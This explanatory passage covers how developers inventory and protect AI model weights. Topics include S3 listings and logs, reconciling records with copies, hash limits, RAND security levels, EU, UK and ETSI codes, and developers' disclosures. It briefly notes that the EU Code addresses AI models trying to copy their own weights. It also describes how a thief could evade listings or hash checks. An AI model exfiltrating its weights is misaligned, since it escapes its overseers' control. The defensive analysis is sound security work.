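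A listing's settings also affect which files it includes. In buckets that keep old versions of files, deleting a file only hides it behind a marker. A listing of current versions leaves out the hidden file, although a principal with the right permission can still read it. AWS also lets customers list all versions, but that listing may still miss a file added shortly before it.

Copies that exist only briefly are a bigger gap. Suppose that an engineer copies the weights to "scratch" at a random time and deletes the copy an hour later. A daily listing captures the state of the bucket about once every 24 hours, so the chance that it includes the copy is:

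1 hour ÷ 24 hours ≈ 4%

A weekly listing has a 1 in 168 chance, or about 0.6%, of catching a copy that exists for one hour. If engineers make 30 such copies at unrelated times, a daily listing has about a 72% chance of catching at least one, because 1 − (23/24)³⁰ ≈ 0.72. A thief who knows when the listing runs can avoid it altogether, and an hour is plenty of time to take the weights.

Logs close much of this gap because they still show that a copy existed after it has been deleted. AWS's *Discovering your data with S3 Metadata tables* describes a journal table that gains a row, in near real time, whenever somebody adds, changes or deletes a file. The copy in "scratch" would have one row for its creation and another for its deletion. The creation row includes the file's size, its ETag, the sender's IP address and the AWS account that made the request. Software can watch for new files above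 a certain size, open a provisional record for each and send it to the likely owner to complete.

The same AWS feature offers a live inventory table, which usually reflects changes within an hour. AWS suggests using it to find files with missing tags. If every registered copy carries a tag with its identifier, an untagged file is probably unregistered. But the table shows only what is in the bucket now, so it is of little help in finding a copy that was added and later removed.

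The journal starts only when the developer switches it on. It isn't available for directory buckets, so a developer who saves checkpoints in those gets only a daily listing. The journal also doesn't record reads. If a thief copies the weights to a bucket in their own AWS account, the new file appears in the thief's journal, and the only trace on the developer's side is a read. The developer can record reads, and the role behind each request, by turning on object-level logging in CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log. This logging is off by default and costs extra.

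### Reconciling 40 records with 46 copies

Suppose that the inventory lists 40 copies of models, and that a listing of all the developer's buckets finds 46. Software compares the two and finds 37 matches, where a file with the recorded hash is in the recorded place. That leaves:

40 − 37 = 3 records with no matching copy (missing)

46 − 37 = 9 copies with no matching record (unregistered)

The totals differ by only six, but there are 12 discrepancies to explain. Matching missing copies with unregistered ones can resolve some of them quickly. If a missing copy and an unregistered one have the same hash, somebody has probably moved the file, and the developer needs to correct the recorded location and check the policy on the new bucket. If they have the same location but different hashes, somebody has replaced the file. That could be a routine update or tampering, and the serving system shouldn't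 load the new file until the developer knows which.

If one pair turns out to be a moved file, two missing copies and eight unregistered ones remain. The developer first checks S3 directly for each missing copy, as AWS advises, because a listing can be slightly out of date. If the file is gone, the journal may show why. If a clean-up rule deleted it on the planned date, the developer marks the record as closed but keeps it, since later models may have that checkpoint in their lineage. If a person deleted it early, the developer has to find out whether this was a mistake and whether an old version can be restored.

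The eight unregistered copies are more urgent because they may be open to the wrong people. The safest first step is to block access to them, because deleting them immediately could destroy a team's only copy of a checkpoint or evidence of a theft. The developer can then use the logs to find out who created each copy and who has read it since.

Suppose five of the eight have the same hash as a registered model. They are duplicates, and the developer can delete them unless their owners have a reason to keep them. The other three have unfamiliar hashes, so they could be new fine-tuned models, converted copies of old ones or something unrelated. Their owners either register or delete them, and the developer can delete any that nobody claims by a deadline.

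Deleting a copy doesn't undo an earlier exposure. If a copy spent two months in the "scratch" bucket while every engineer could read it, the developer has to check the read logs for that period. Without those logs, the developer can't rule out that somebody took the weights.

The 37 matches still need a policy check, because a copy can have the right location and contents while its bucket allows access to a fourth role that isn't in the record.

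### Why matching by hash misses some copies

Some mismatches come from how S3 computes its fingerprints. Programs usually upload large files in parts. According to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*, the service hashes each part, combines those hashes and hashes them again, then appends the number of parts to form the ETag. If one engineer uploads the 140 GB file in 1,000 parts and another uploads it in 2,000, the same weights get different ETags. An S3 listing includes the ETag and the name of any other checksum method in use, but not the value of that checksum.

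Copying a file can also change its stored checksum even though the data stays the same. For a file uploaded in parts, S3 can store a checksum of the whole file only if that checksum is a CRC, which is designed to catch accidental errors. A CRC is adequate for finding ordinary copies, but an attacker can construct an altered file with the same CRC.

In August 2025, AWS introduced a partial remedy: a batch job that computes hashes, including SHA-256, for billions of stored files without downloading them (AWS, *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content*, 2025). The job can hash each file as a whole (AWS, *Compute checksums*). A developer who runs it this way on every bucket can compare the hashes directly, however each file was uploaded.

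No hash of the file can match two copies of a model whose bytes differ, and many ordinary operations change the bytes:

- Compressing the weights produces a different file.
- Re-splitting a model from 500 files into 100 changes every file's hash, though the numbers inside are the same.
- Converting from Pickle to Safetensors rearranges the data.
- Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 140 GB model to about 35 GB. The result is slightly less accurate but still valuable.
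- Encrypting the weights before upload makes them look like random data, and encrypting them again with a new key gives another hash. S3's own encryption causes less trouble because its checksums work the same way whichever encryption setting the bucket uses, although the ETag may differ.

Hash matching is good at finding copies that colleagues made for convenience, which may well be most copies. But a thief can defeat it by changing a single byte, so it cannot rule out hidden copies.

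File size can also narrow the search for model weights. Few files in a company are as large, so a reviewer can examine every file above, say, 20 GB, and every folder whose smaller files add up to that much. A program can also open each file and hash the blocks of numbers inside, which still works after the weights have been re-split into different files and after most format changes. But the program needs permission to read every bucket, so an attacker who took it over could read all the weights. Checking logs is safer. If a role read 140 GB from "weights-prod" and wrote 35 GB to "scratch" a few minutes later, the new file is probably a compressed or converted copy, whatever its hash.

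### Copies outside cloud storage

Even a complete list of storage buckets leaves out many copies of a model's weights on the machines that run it. Each machine loads the weights into memory and often keeps them on a local disk as well. A popular model may run on hundreds of machines, with more added when demand rises, so listing each one would be pointless. The inventory can instead record the group of machines and the software that manages it.

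Caches are easier to overlook because many programs that download a model automatically keep the files so that the next start is faster. An engineer who tests a model once on a shared machine may leave the weights there for months. Laptops can also hold forgotten copies, and if a laptop is lost, its copy is outside the organization's control. Device management software can search shared machines and laptops for large model files, though it may miss some.

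Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or security flaws, sometimes receive a copy of the weights. The developer can't scan their systems, so it has to write the inventory record from the agreement, listing the recipient's name, the permitted location and the deadline for deleting the files. It then has to ask for written confirmation of the deletion. An evaluator who only sends questions to the model over the internet doesn't hold a copy, so the developer doesn't need to keep this record for them.

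All these copies begin with a read from storage, so CloudTrail's log of reads is the best starting point for finding them. If a serving-reader session downloads the full weights to an address with no serving machine, that download needs an explanation.

### How Google catalogues data at scale

*Goods* (Halevy, Korn and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google catalogue that listed 26 billion datasets across six storage systems. At one second per dataset, a thousand machines would have needed about 300 days to go through them all. Roughly a billion datasets disappeared every day, and nearly as many new ones appeared.

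Google's Goods system searched storage systems for files, so teams didn't have to register them, and collected basic facts such as size, owners and access permissions. It then read activity logs to work out which programs had produced and used each dataset. To reduce processing, it read only a sample of the log entries and followed each chain of datasets for only a few steps. A sample is enough to show that a daily job writes to a dataset, but it would probably miss a single unauthorised copy.

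Goods also grouped related files, merging the pieces of a split dataset into one entry and clustering daily versions of a dataset by ignoring the dates in their names. If the owner of a few files in a cluster was known, Goods could assign the same owner to the rest. A catalogue of checkpoints could ignore step numbers in the same way. Inferring access permissions like this is risky, though, because it could hide the one badly protected copy among a hundred that a reviewer needs to find.

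Goods computed fingerprints that could match similar as well as identical content. These suit datasets, because two versions share most of their records and would still match after someone changed a few lines. Weights are harder to match because compression or encryption removes the similarity.

Keeping the catalogue clean was also difficult. Twice early in the project, it filled with so many outdated entries that the team had to stop most of its processing for several days. The team couldn't ignore short-lived files, because some were the only link between two lasting datasets. Eventually, the team decided to mark each outdated entry first and delete it 24 hours later if it still met the conditions for deletion.

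The 26 billion included only datasets that every Google engineer could read. Halevy and colleagues expected the number to more than double once they added restricted datasets and more storage systems. Google built Goods mainly to help engineers find and reuse data, whereas a security team would have started with the restricted data. Security was a side benefit. For example, engineers used Goods to find every dataset in a format that contained personal information and to warn the owners about policy violations.

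Google's more recent system, described by Novak and colleagues, does more to control how people use data. Sensors in Google's storage and processing software record each read, write and deletion, along with the job and storage location involved. Google combines these records with engineers' statements about what a job was for. The automatic records cover more than the statements do, but they can suggest false links. For example, a shared service that reads thousands of datasets may appear to connect all of them.

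Google uses these records to build a graph of how data became models, and can query it for, among other things, an inventory of all models. Novak and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a model and its data is lost if somebody copies the model without its history. Somebody then has to attach the description of the training data to the copy by hand. They give the similar case of a researcher with several filtered versions of one economics dataset, where the name alone doesn't identify which version went into a model.

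Google also checks a training job before it runs. The job has to declare all its inputs and outputs, and a policy engine compares the labels on the data with the rules for its use. If a dataset isn't approved for training, the engine can block the job. A further check during processing can remove individual items. It is better to find a forbidden dataset before training, because training a large model is expensive and the results are hard to reproduce. Before the first checkpoint exists, a developer could also use the declared outputs to create an inventory record and check the destination bucket's policy.

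The paper by Novak and colleagues is good evidence that a large company can run such checks, but it doesn't measure how many copies they miss or how often they block legitimate work.

### Bills of materials and signatures

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, which helps its users check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, working with the European Commission, agreed on the minimum that such a list should contain.

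The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026) sorts an inventory's elements into seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The model elements include an identifier, a version, a producer, a hash and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The dataset elements include the dataset's origin, its hash and whether it holds personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive data. Whoever compiles the inventory signs it so that readers can detect later changes.

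These elements overlap with about half of the inventory record for "weights-prod". They don't include the location of each copy, the accounts that may read it or the date for deleting it. A bill of materials describes what went into a product, and one document can serve thousands of copies. It has a field for security controls, but an entry such as "role-based access" wouldn't help anyone find the copy in "scratch".

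A bill of materials is still useful to an inventory. When a developer downloads a model from another company, the accompanying bill can fill in the model's lineage and supply a hash to check the download against. The hash may be missing, because an author without access to the file can enter it as unknown. Shared identifiers also help two organisations confirm that they mean the same version, for instance when an outside evaluator reports that it has deleted its copy.

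The G7 guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will be binding once in effect. The G7 group states that a bill of materials isn't enough on its own and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Model signing makes it possible to detect changes to a model's files. When a model is ready, the release software hashes each file, lists the names and hashes, and signs the list with a private key. Before loading the model, the serving system checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again, and compares the new hashes with the list. The check fails if anyone has altered or replaced a file.

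A hash in the inventory gives weaker protection than a signature, because an attacker who can edit both the weights and the inventory can replace the weights and the hash. With signing, the attacker would also need the secret key. But a signature remains valid on an old version of the model with a known flaw, so the serving system has to check the inventory to learn which version is current. Signing also doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can ignore the signature and run the weights.

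### Completing the inventory or refusing by default

Security guidance often puts the inventory first, because a developer can't limit a bucket to a short list of permitted roles, or delete a checkpoint, without knowing that it exists. The NIST guide recommends a survey of assets before a move to zero trust, Google's *Security assurance in the age of generative AI* (2025) includes "Create an asset inventory" among its steps, and EU rules call for a registry of the places that hold weights.

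The opposing view is that the inventory will never be finished, so protection shouldn't depend on it. *Goods* supports this, since even Google's catalogue left out restricted data and had to handle about a billion additions and a billion deletions a day. acolyer.org's commentary on *Goods* (2016) called strict central control of a company's data an "ever-losing battle". However, the writer was praising a way to find useful data and didn't discuss how to handle copies that nobody should be able to read.

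A developer can protect those copies by denying access by default. Organisation-wide rules, such as those on AWS, can block access from outside the company to every bucket, known or unknown. A stricter rule would also block employees unless the file has a label that permits the access. Most people would then be unable to read an unregistered copy, and an engineer who needed it would have to register it first, which would help complete the inventory.

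The strict version can also block a lot of legitimate work. Novak and colleagues describe a choice between "fail open", where data with a missing label stays usable, and "fail closed", where the system blocks it. They recommend deciding label by label, and blocking when the missing label concerns something like legal compliance. Blocking data for every missing label might do more harm than good if engineers under time pressure attach whatever label lets their job run, because the inventory would then look complete but contain wrong labels.

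Model weights are easier to inventory than datasets because a company has few finished models but may have billions of datasets. It can choose a handful of buckets for storing weights, let only a fixed list of roles access each one, and treat any large model file found elsewhere as an error. It would then have a complete list of approved locations, even if it never had a complete list of copies. A full inventory of datasets is much less realistic, so it makes sense to start with the most sensitive ones and those used to train important models.

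Blocking access before taking inventory makes the most sense for weights, because a rule applies to forgotten copies immediately, while a search may take months to find them. The developer still needs to know beforehand which programs use the weights, or the rule will cut off those it missed. It can learn which roles use each bucket from a few weeks of read logs, which are quicker to collect than an inventory of everything inside. Neither the rule nor the inventory controls a copy already downloaded to an evaluator's server or an engineer's laptop, so the number of people who can download the weights has to stay small.

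## What experts and regulators ask for, and what AI developers report doing

Security specialists disagree about how small that number has to be. The most detailed recommendations are in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation. It covers where a developer should keep weights, how many copies it should allow and how many people should have access to them. The report is more than two years old and some of the technology it describes has changed, but the EU's later rules closely resemble it.

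### How RAND reached its recommendations

RAND interviewed 32 experts, or 31 by the count in its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies. The rest came from government security agencies, the security industry and research on insider threats. More than half therefore had experience working at these companies, which helps with accuracy but may also have biased their view of what is practical.

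RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. RAND included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the attack thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that aren't public.

RAND also defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For each class, the experts scored each attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an ordinary technology company with basic security. RAND then set five security levels, one for each class. A defence belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it stops scores above 1. For example, if an attack scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 2 for crime syndicates, the third class, the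 defence first appears at level 3. Some of these placements changed after further rounds with the experts.

The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion. It overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

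This is a sensible way to collect what practitioners know, including things they can't publish. It doesn't measure how much any defence reduces the chance of theft, because nobody compared companies that had the defence with companies that didn't. RAND found more agreement on which measures belong at each level than on which are most effective. A developer with a limited budget has more need to know which are most effective.

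### Misconfigured storage and extra copies

Two of the 38 attacks correspond directly to access control and inventory. In one, a mistake in a policy or setting leaves data open, or an organisation fails to put a written policy into effect. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 data breaches in the United States, over 11% of which involved accidental disclosure by an organisation. It also cites nearly 23,000 databases that criminals held to ransom after a common misconfiguration left them without a password.

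The other attack uses a copy with weaker protection than the original. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups and research teams' local copies, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others are leftovers, like the copy in the "scratch" bucket. These include training checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to delete.

RAND's examples of extra copies include a stolen laptop with the records of millions of US veterans, Uber backups in a less secure test environment, and a USB stick with Heathrow Airport's security plans that an employee dropped in the street. None involves model weights, but they show that copies end up outside the controls on the originals in many kinds of organisation. There is no obvious reason why AI companies would be different, though the examples are little evidence of how often it happens there. A model's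 size offers only limited protection, since a 140 GB model fits on an ordinary USB stick.

RAND treats each kind of attack as a separate path to the weights, so good security on one path doesn't make up for an unprotected copy on another. Its experts differed relatively little about misconfiguration, extra copies and stolen credentials, and far more about bribery, physical intrusion and eavesdropping on electronic signals. The case for inventory and zero-trust access control therefore rests on the part of RAND's work where its experts agreed most.

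### What each security level requires

The table gives RAND's main requirements for storage and access. Each level also includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be | Who may reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Mostly in standard cloud storage, encrypted | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant employees, which can mean the whole development team |
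| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations | Up to 100 people with limited output, 50 on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate machines, with hardware limits on outgoing data | No third parties, and stricter vetting of staff |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | An isolated network, or devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody without a trusted colleague present |

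In its summary of level 2, RAND describes centralising all copies in a limited number of monitored systems as critical. The detailed requirements are looser and allow untracked copies inside the company's network, as long as every copy has the same protection and the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. A developer could therefore meet level 2 without a complete inventory, but it would still need something like the reconciliation of 40 records with 46 copies.

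At level 3, employees can no longer make copies on their own. Each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and the approval fixes the number of copies. This also makes the inventory much easier to keep, because each record can begin with an approval instead of a search for existing copies.

The policy on "weights-prod" lets an engineer who may take on the serving-reader role download the weights with ordinary read requests. Level 3 also prohibits this. RAND wants even authorised people to have no direct read access, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. A list of named accounts can still admit the serving machines, but people have to use an interface that does not return the full weights.

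RAND suggests three ways to let people work with model weights while making the weights harder to steal. The first is a reviewed service that runs the model and returns only its answers, or the limited signals that fine-tuning needs. The review has to be careful, because if a function returns even a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. The second is a server where researchers can run any code they like, but which limits how much data leaves it. The third, for people who need unrestricted access, is an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

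The limit on outgoing data protects some models much better than others. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take a 1,000 GB model. But a thief can store the weights at lower precision or take only part of the model, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. That leaves 100 GB, which one researcher could take in a little over eight years. If an attacker controlled the accounts of 50 researchers, the theft would take:

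100 GB ÷ (50 × 1 GB per month) = 2 months

The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter. One researcher could take that in just under three years, and 50 accounts could in about three weeks. RAND concedes that such limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It also notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights and fit none of the three arrangements.

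RAND's experts disagreed most about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND gives no calculation for its limits of 100, 50 and 20, which look like a compromise between the two views.

A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to a thief, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then:

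- with 1,000 people: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
- with 100 people: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%
- with 20 people: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Whatever the true rate is, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of people while it remains small. Restricted interfaces lower the rate for each person rather than the number of people, which is why RAND thinks they can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

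RAND also requires access permissions at level 3 to expire unless somebody renews them. For levels 1 to 4, it requires successive stages of CISA's zero-trust maturity model.

Interviewees told RAND that some companies keep emergency accounts, for instance for legal or operations staff, that can access every encryption key. In the AWS example, the root user has similar power over the bucket policy. A developer that counts only the people named in the policy will miss these accounts.

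### Why weights are easier to contain than ideas

A thief who can't get a model's weights may try to steal the methods used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. It cites an estimate that advances in these methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

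Weights are files, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops. Insights can be in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and they can leak in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights and doubt that a company could isolate them completely. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know everything.

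An inventory of files and a strict bucket policy would do little to stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a competitor. This is a fairly strong reason to protect weights first, because the same effort achieves more there. Securing weights also helps protect methods, since a thief can learn some of a developer's methods by studying the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

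### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, some of these recommendations have become commitments that companies can sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its security measures apply only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website.

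Appendix 4.2 covers unreleased weights, which the Code calls model parameters. It requires a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold them. This is stricter than RAND's level 2, which allows untracked copies. The registry has to cover laptops, test machines and the disks of serving machines, so a list of cloud storage buckets wouldn't be enough. The appendix also requires alerts when somebody copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage, and encryption of weights in storage and in transit.

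Under Appendix 4.3, a company must explicitly authorise each person and piece of software that can reach the weights, and check these authorisations at least every six months. It must also limit the number of people whose access bypasses the hardened interfaces, though the Code sets no numerical limit comparable to RAND's 20, 50 and 100.

Checking permissions every six months is adequate only as a backup to other controls. If an engineer changes teams the day after a check, they can keep access they no longer need for almost six months. If such changes happen at random times, the average delay is about three months, while copying the weights takes minutes. Permissions that expire automatically, as in RAND's level 3, end unneeded access much sooner.

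Appendix 4.1 lists zero-trust architecture among the general measures. Appendix 4.4 adds background checks on people who have or might obtain access to weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The Code covers insider threats from employees and from AI models that try to copy their own weights.

Under the Code, companies should also expect outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This is roughly the kind of capable criminal group that RAND's level 3 should stop.

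A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. But the exemption depends only on capability, and a weaker model may still contain a customer's confidential data or reveal a developer's methods.

The exemption may also cover old checkpoints, because the Code counts each version of a model separately for this comparison. An early checkpoint of a leading model appears to become exempt once some open model surpasses it. A developer that follows the wording closely could then leave that checkpoint out of its registry, even though a thief could use it to continue the training. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more files.

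The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, aren't on the list. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act, but have to prove it in other ways.

The Act's duties for these companies began to apply in August 2025. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine them a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A registry of weights would normally stay confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether a signatory's registry is complete.

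CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. It also suggested that the chapter might shape expectations in other countries. There is no public evidence yet on whether the registry or the six-monthly checks have prevented a theft.

### Broader duties in the UK code and its successor

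The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) applies to many more organisations, including companies that only run somebody else's model and those that control the data. Provision 5.1 requires these organisations to keep "a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets depend on one another. A further provision requires tools to track, authenticate and secure those assets, with version control. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

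The UK government's code is much less specific about weights than the EU Code. Where weights or training data could be confidential, developers have to put "proportionate protections" in place, and the government leaves them to judge what is proportionate. The UK code doesn't require six-monthly checks or a list of every device. A company could satisfy the inventory provision with one entry per model and never record a copy kept in "scratch" storage.

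The UK code is more demanding about training data. Developers may keep data from non-public sources only in their training and development environments, which they have to separate from other systems under the principle of least privilege. They have to document where public data came from, and the code recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date of collection. If somebody later reports that a website contained poisoned text on certain days, developers can use these records to check whether they collected it.

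In the government's consultation, 80% of respondents supported its plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The ideas are therefore uncontroversial, at least among people who answer consultations, but these figures aren't evidence that organisations follow the principles or that the principles work.

In December 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include many technology companies, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* lists the asset inventory as the fifth principle, as in the UK code.

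ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes an ETSI standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. A standard is useful mainly because a customer can require it in a contract, which makes an otherwise voluntary inventory an obligation.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends recording where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, classifying data by sensitivity and setting access controls to match. This fills a gap in the EU Code, whose registry covers weights but not datasets.

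### The dispute over prescriptive rules

Some companies object that governments shouldn't dictate security measures in such detail. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. RAND describes a more technical worry that a fixed list of measures can draw a company's attention away from its own weaknesses.

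Appendix 4.2 of the EU Code specifies that encryption keys should be stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside an individual computer. A developer that keeps its weights in a cloud bucket is more likely to use the provider's key management service, which protects keys on separate hardware. RAND recommends a key management system for the same purpose. Under a literal reading of the Code, this arrangement would not comply, even though it may be just as secure.

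The Code partly addresses this objection. Each measure has an objective, such as accountability over all copies of the weights, and a company that departs from the listed measure has to achieve the same objective by other means. The developer in the example could therefore keep its cloud keys and explain why they are equivalent to the listed measure.

RAND also argues for common benchmarks because the theft of a dangerous model could harm many people outside the company. General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which is reasonable when the organisation itself would suffer most of the harm from a breach. If every AI developer decides privately what counts as secure, governments can't compare developers' promises, and one security team's mistake may affect everyone. RAND nevertheless describes its own levels as a guide for security teams,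 not a compliance standard.

The objection is much weaker against an inventory than against a particular chip. The registry requirement specifies what a company must know but not how to find it out, so a developer can use listings, logs or registration. Knowing where its weights are is unlikely to make a company's weights less safe. The stronger complaint is about cost, particularly for measures that slow down research. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about those measures.

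### The strongest state attackers

Access policies on a cloud bucket would not reliably stop an operation by one of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against such an attacker with off-the-shelf products and standard practice, and that its security level 5, which is meant to withstand these attacks, was not yet achievable.

An access policy protects the weights only if the system enforcing it works correctly. On "weights-prod", AWS checks that a request carries a valid credential for serving-reader, but an attacker who can forge credentials passes the check. RAND cites the SolarWinds campaign, in which attackers forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud. States also collect software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about. An earlier RAND study found that after an exploit developer discovers such a flaw, a median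 of five years passes before somebody else does. An attacker with several of these flaws may be able to take over the serving machine, which is authorized to read the weights.

States can also bribe or threaten someone on the list, or get their own candidate hired there. An access policy can reduce the number of people on the list, but some people will still have access.

Even disconnecting a network doesn't fully isolate it. One expert told RAND that tests detected unintended communication about 300 times a year on classified networks that should have no outside connection.

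One proposal that goes beyond access policies is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. The processor creates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that auditors have approved and signed, and that code returns only the model's answers. An administrator who copies the file gets only encrypted data. RAND found overwhelming support for this among its experts, but in 2024 the versions for AI processors didn't protect against physical tampering.

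At level 4, RAND also recommends cables or other hardware that physically limit outgoing data to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 7 GB for the 140 GB model. Software can't override this limit, so it works even if an attacker has taken over the whole system. But the limit also makes it hard to serve a popular model or move it to a new data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet level 4. If so, no bucket is suitable for that level, however good its policy is.

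For level 5, RAND proposed sealed devices that store the weights, run the model and have no function for outputting the weights. It knew of no such device and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

Some of the experts thought that level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Professional background may explain some of this disagreement. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, people from traditional cybersecurity questioned the value of measures such as shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

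The intelligence experts may know of undisclosed attacks, and several of RAND's interviewees said that most operations by the strongest states never become known. Outsiders can't check this, so the evidence on the most serious threat is the hardest to assess.

### Developers' own accounts

Leading developers have published some information about who can reach their weights. In June 2024, OpenAI reported that an internal service for its research systems, AccessManager, grants temporary access under a least-privilege policy, and that access to stored research weights needs approval from more than one person. The storage connects privately to OpenAI's own systems, which reduces its exposure to the internet. These measures closely resemble the network condition on "weights-prod" and the approval system described with it.

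Anthropic announced stricter protection for its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are large, these limits give the security team time to notice a theft in progress. The company said the controls were meant mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Shortly before the announcement, it had narrowed the security standard behind these controls to exclude sophisticated insiders.

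Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels to recommend how strongly to protect a model, with higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations show what the company considers necessary, but they aren't evidence that it has achieved those levels.

OpenAI and Anthropic described procedures in these accounts but didn't say how many people have access. Two-person approval, for example, could apply to ten engineers or a thousand. Neither company can therefore be compared with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people.

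Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires developers to give evaluation teams, including outside evaluators, adequate access while taking account of the security risk. That access may include a model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. RAND's level 4, however, forbids any third-party access to weights. Developers can follow both if outside evaluators work through a restricted interface, but some research needs more access than that.

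In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. If such access ever includes weights, the inventory should list these people by name, and their accounts should undergo the same checks as employees' accounts. The arrangement also benefits security because independent people inside the company may notice gaps that its own staff no longer see, and METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions.

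Public statements like these are useful evidence of what a developer intends. Employees, customers and regulators can hold a company to the controls it describes, and the company would take a considerable risk by inventing them. The statements are much weaker evidence that the controls cover every copy of the weights and training data. A developer can honestly report that two people approve every request to its main storage without knowing that an unregistered checkpoint is open to all its engineers.

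US state laws are beginning to require more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may have no duty under this law to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and faster incident reports than California's from January 2027.

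Published frameworks are still self-reports. But in July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with enough access could compare a sample of the roles that read the weights last month with the approved list, or search storage for large files that have no inventory record. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors may run such tests themselves or have to rely on the developer's documents.

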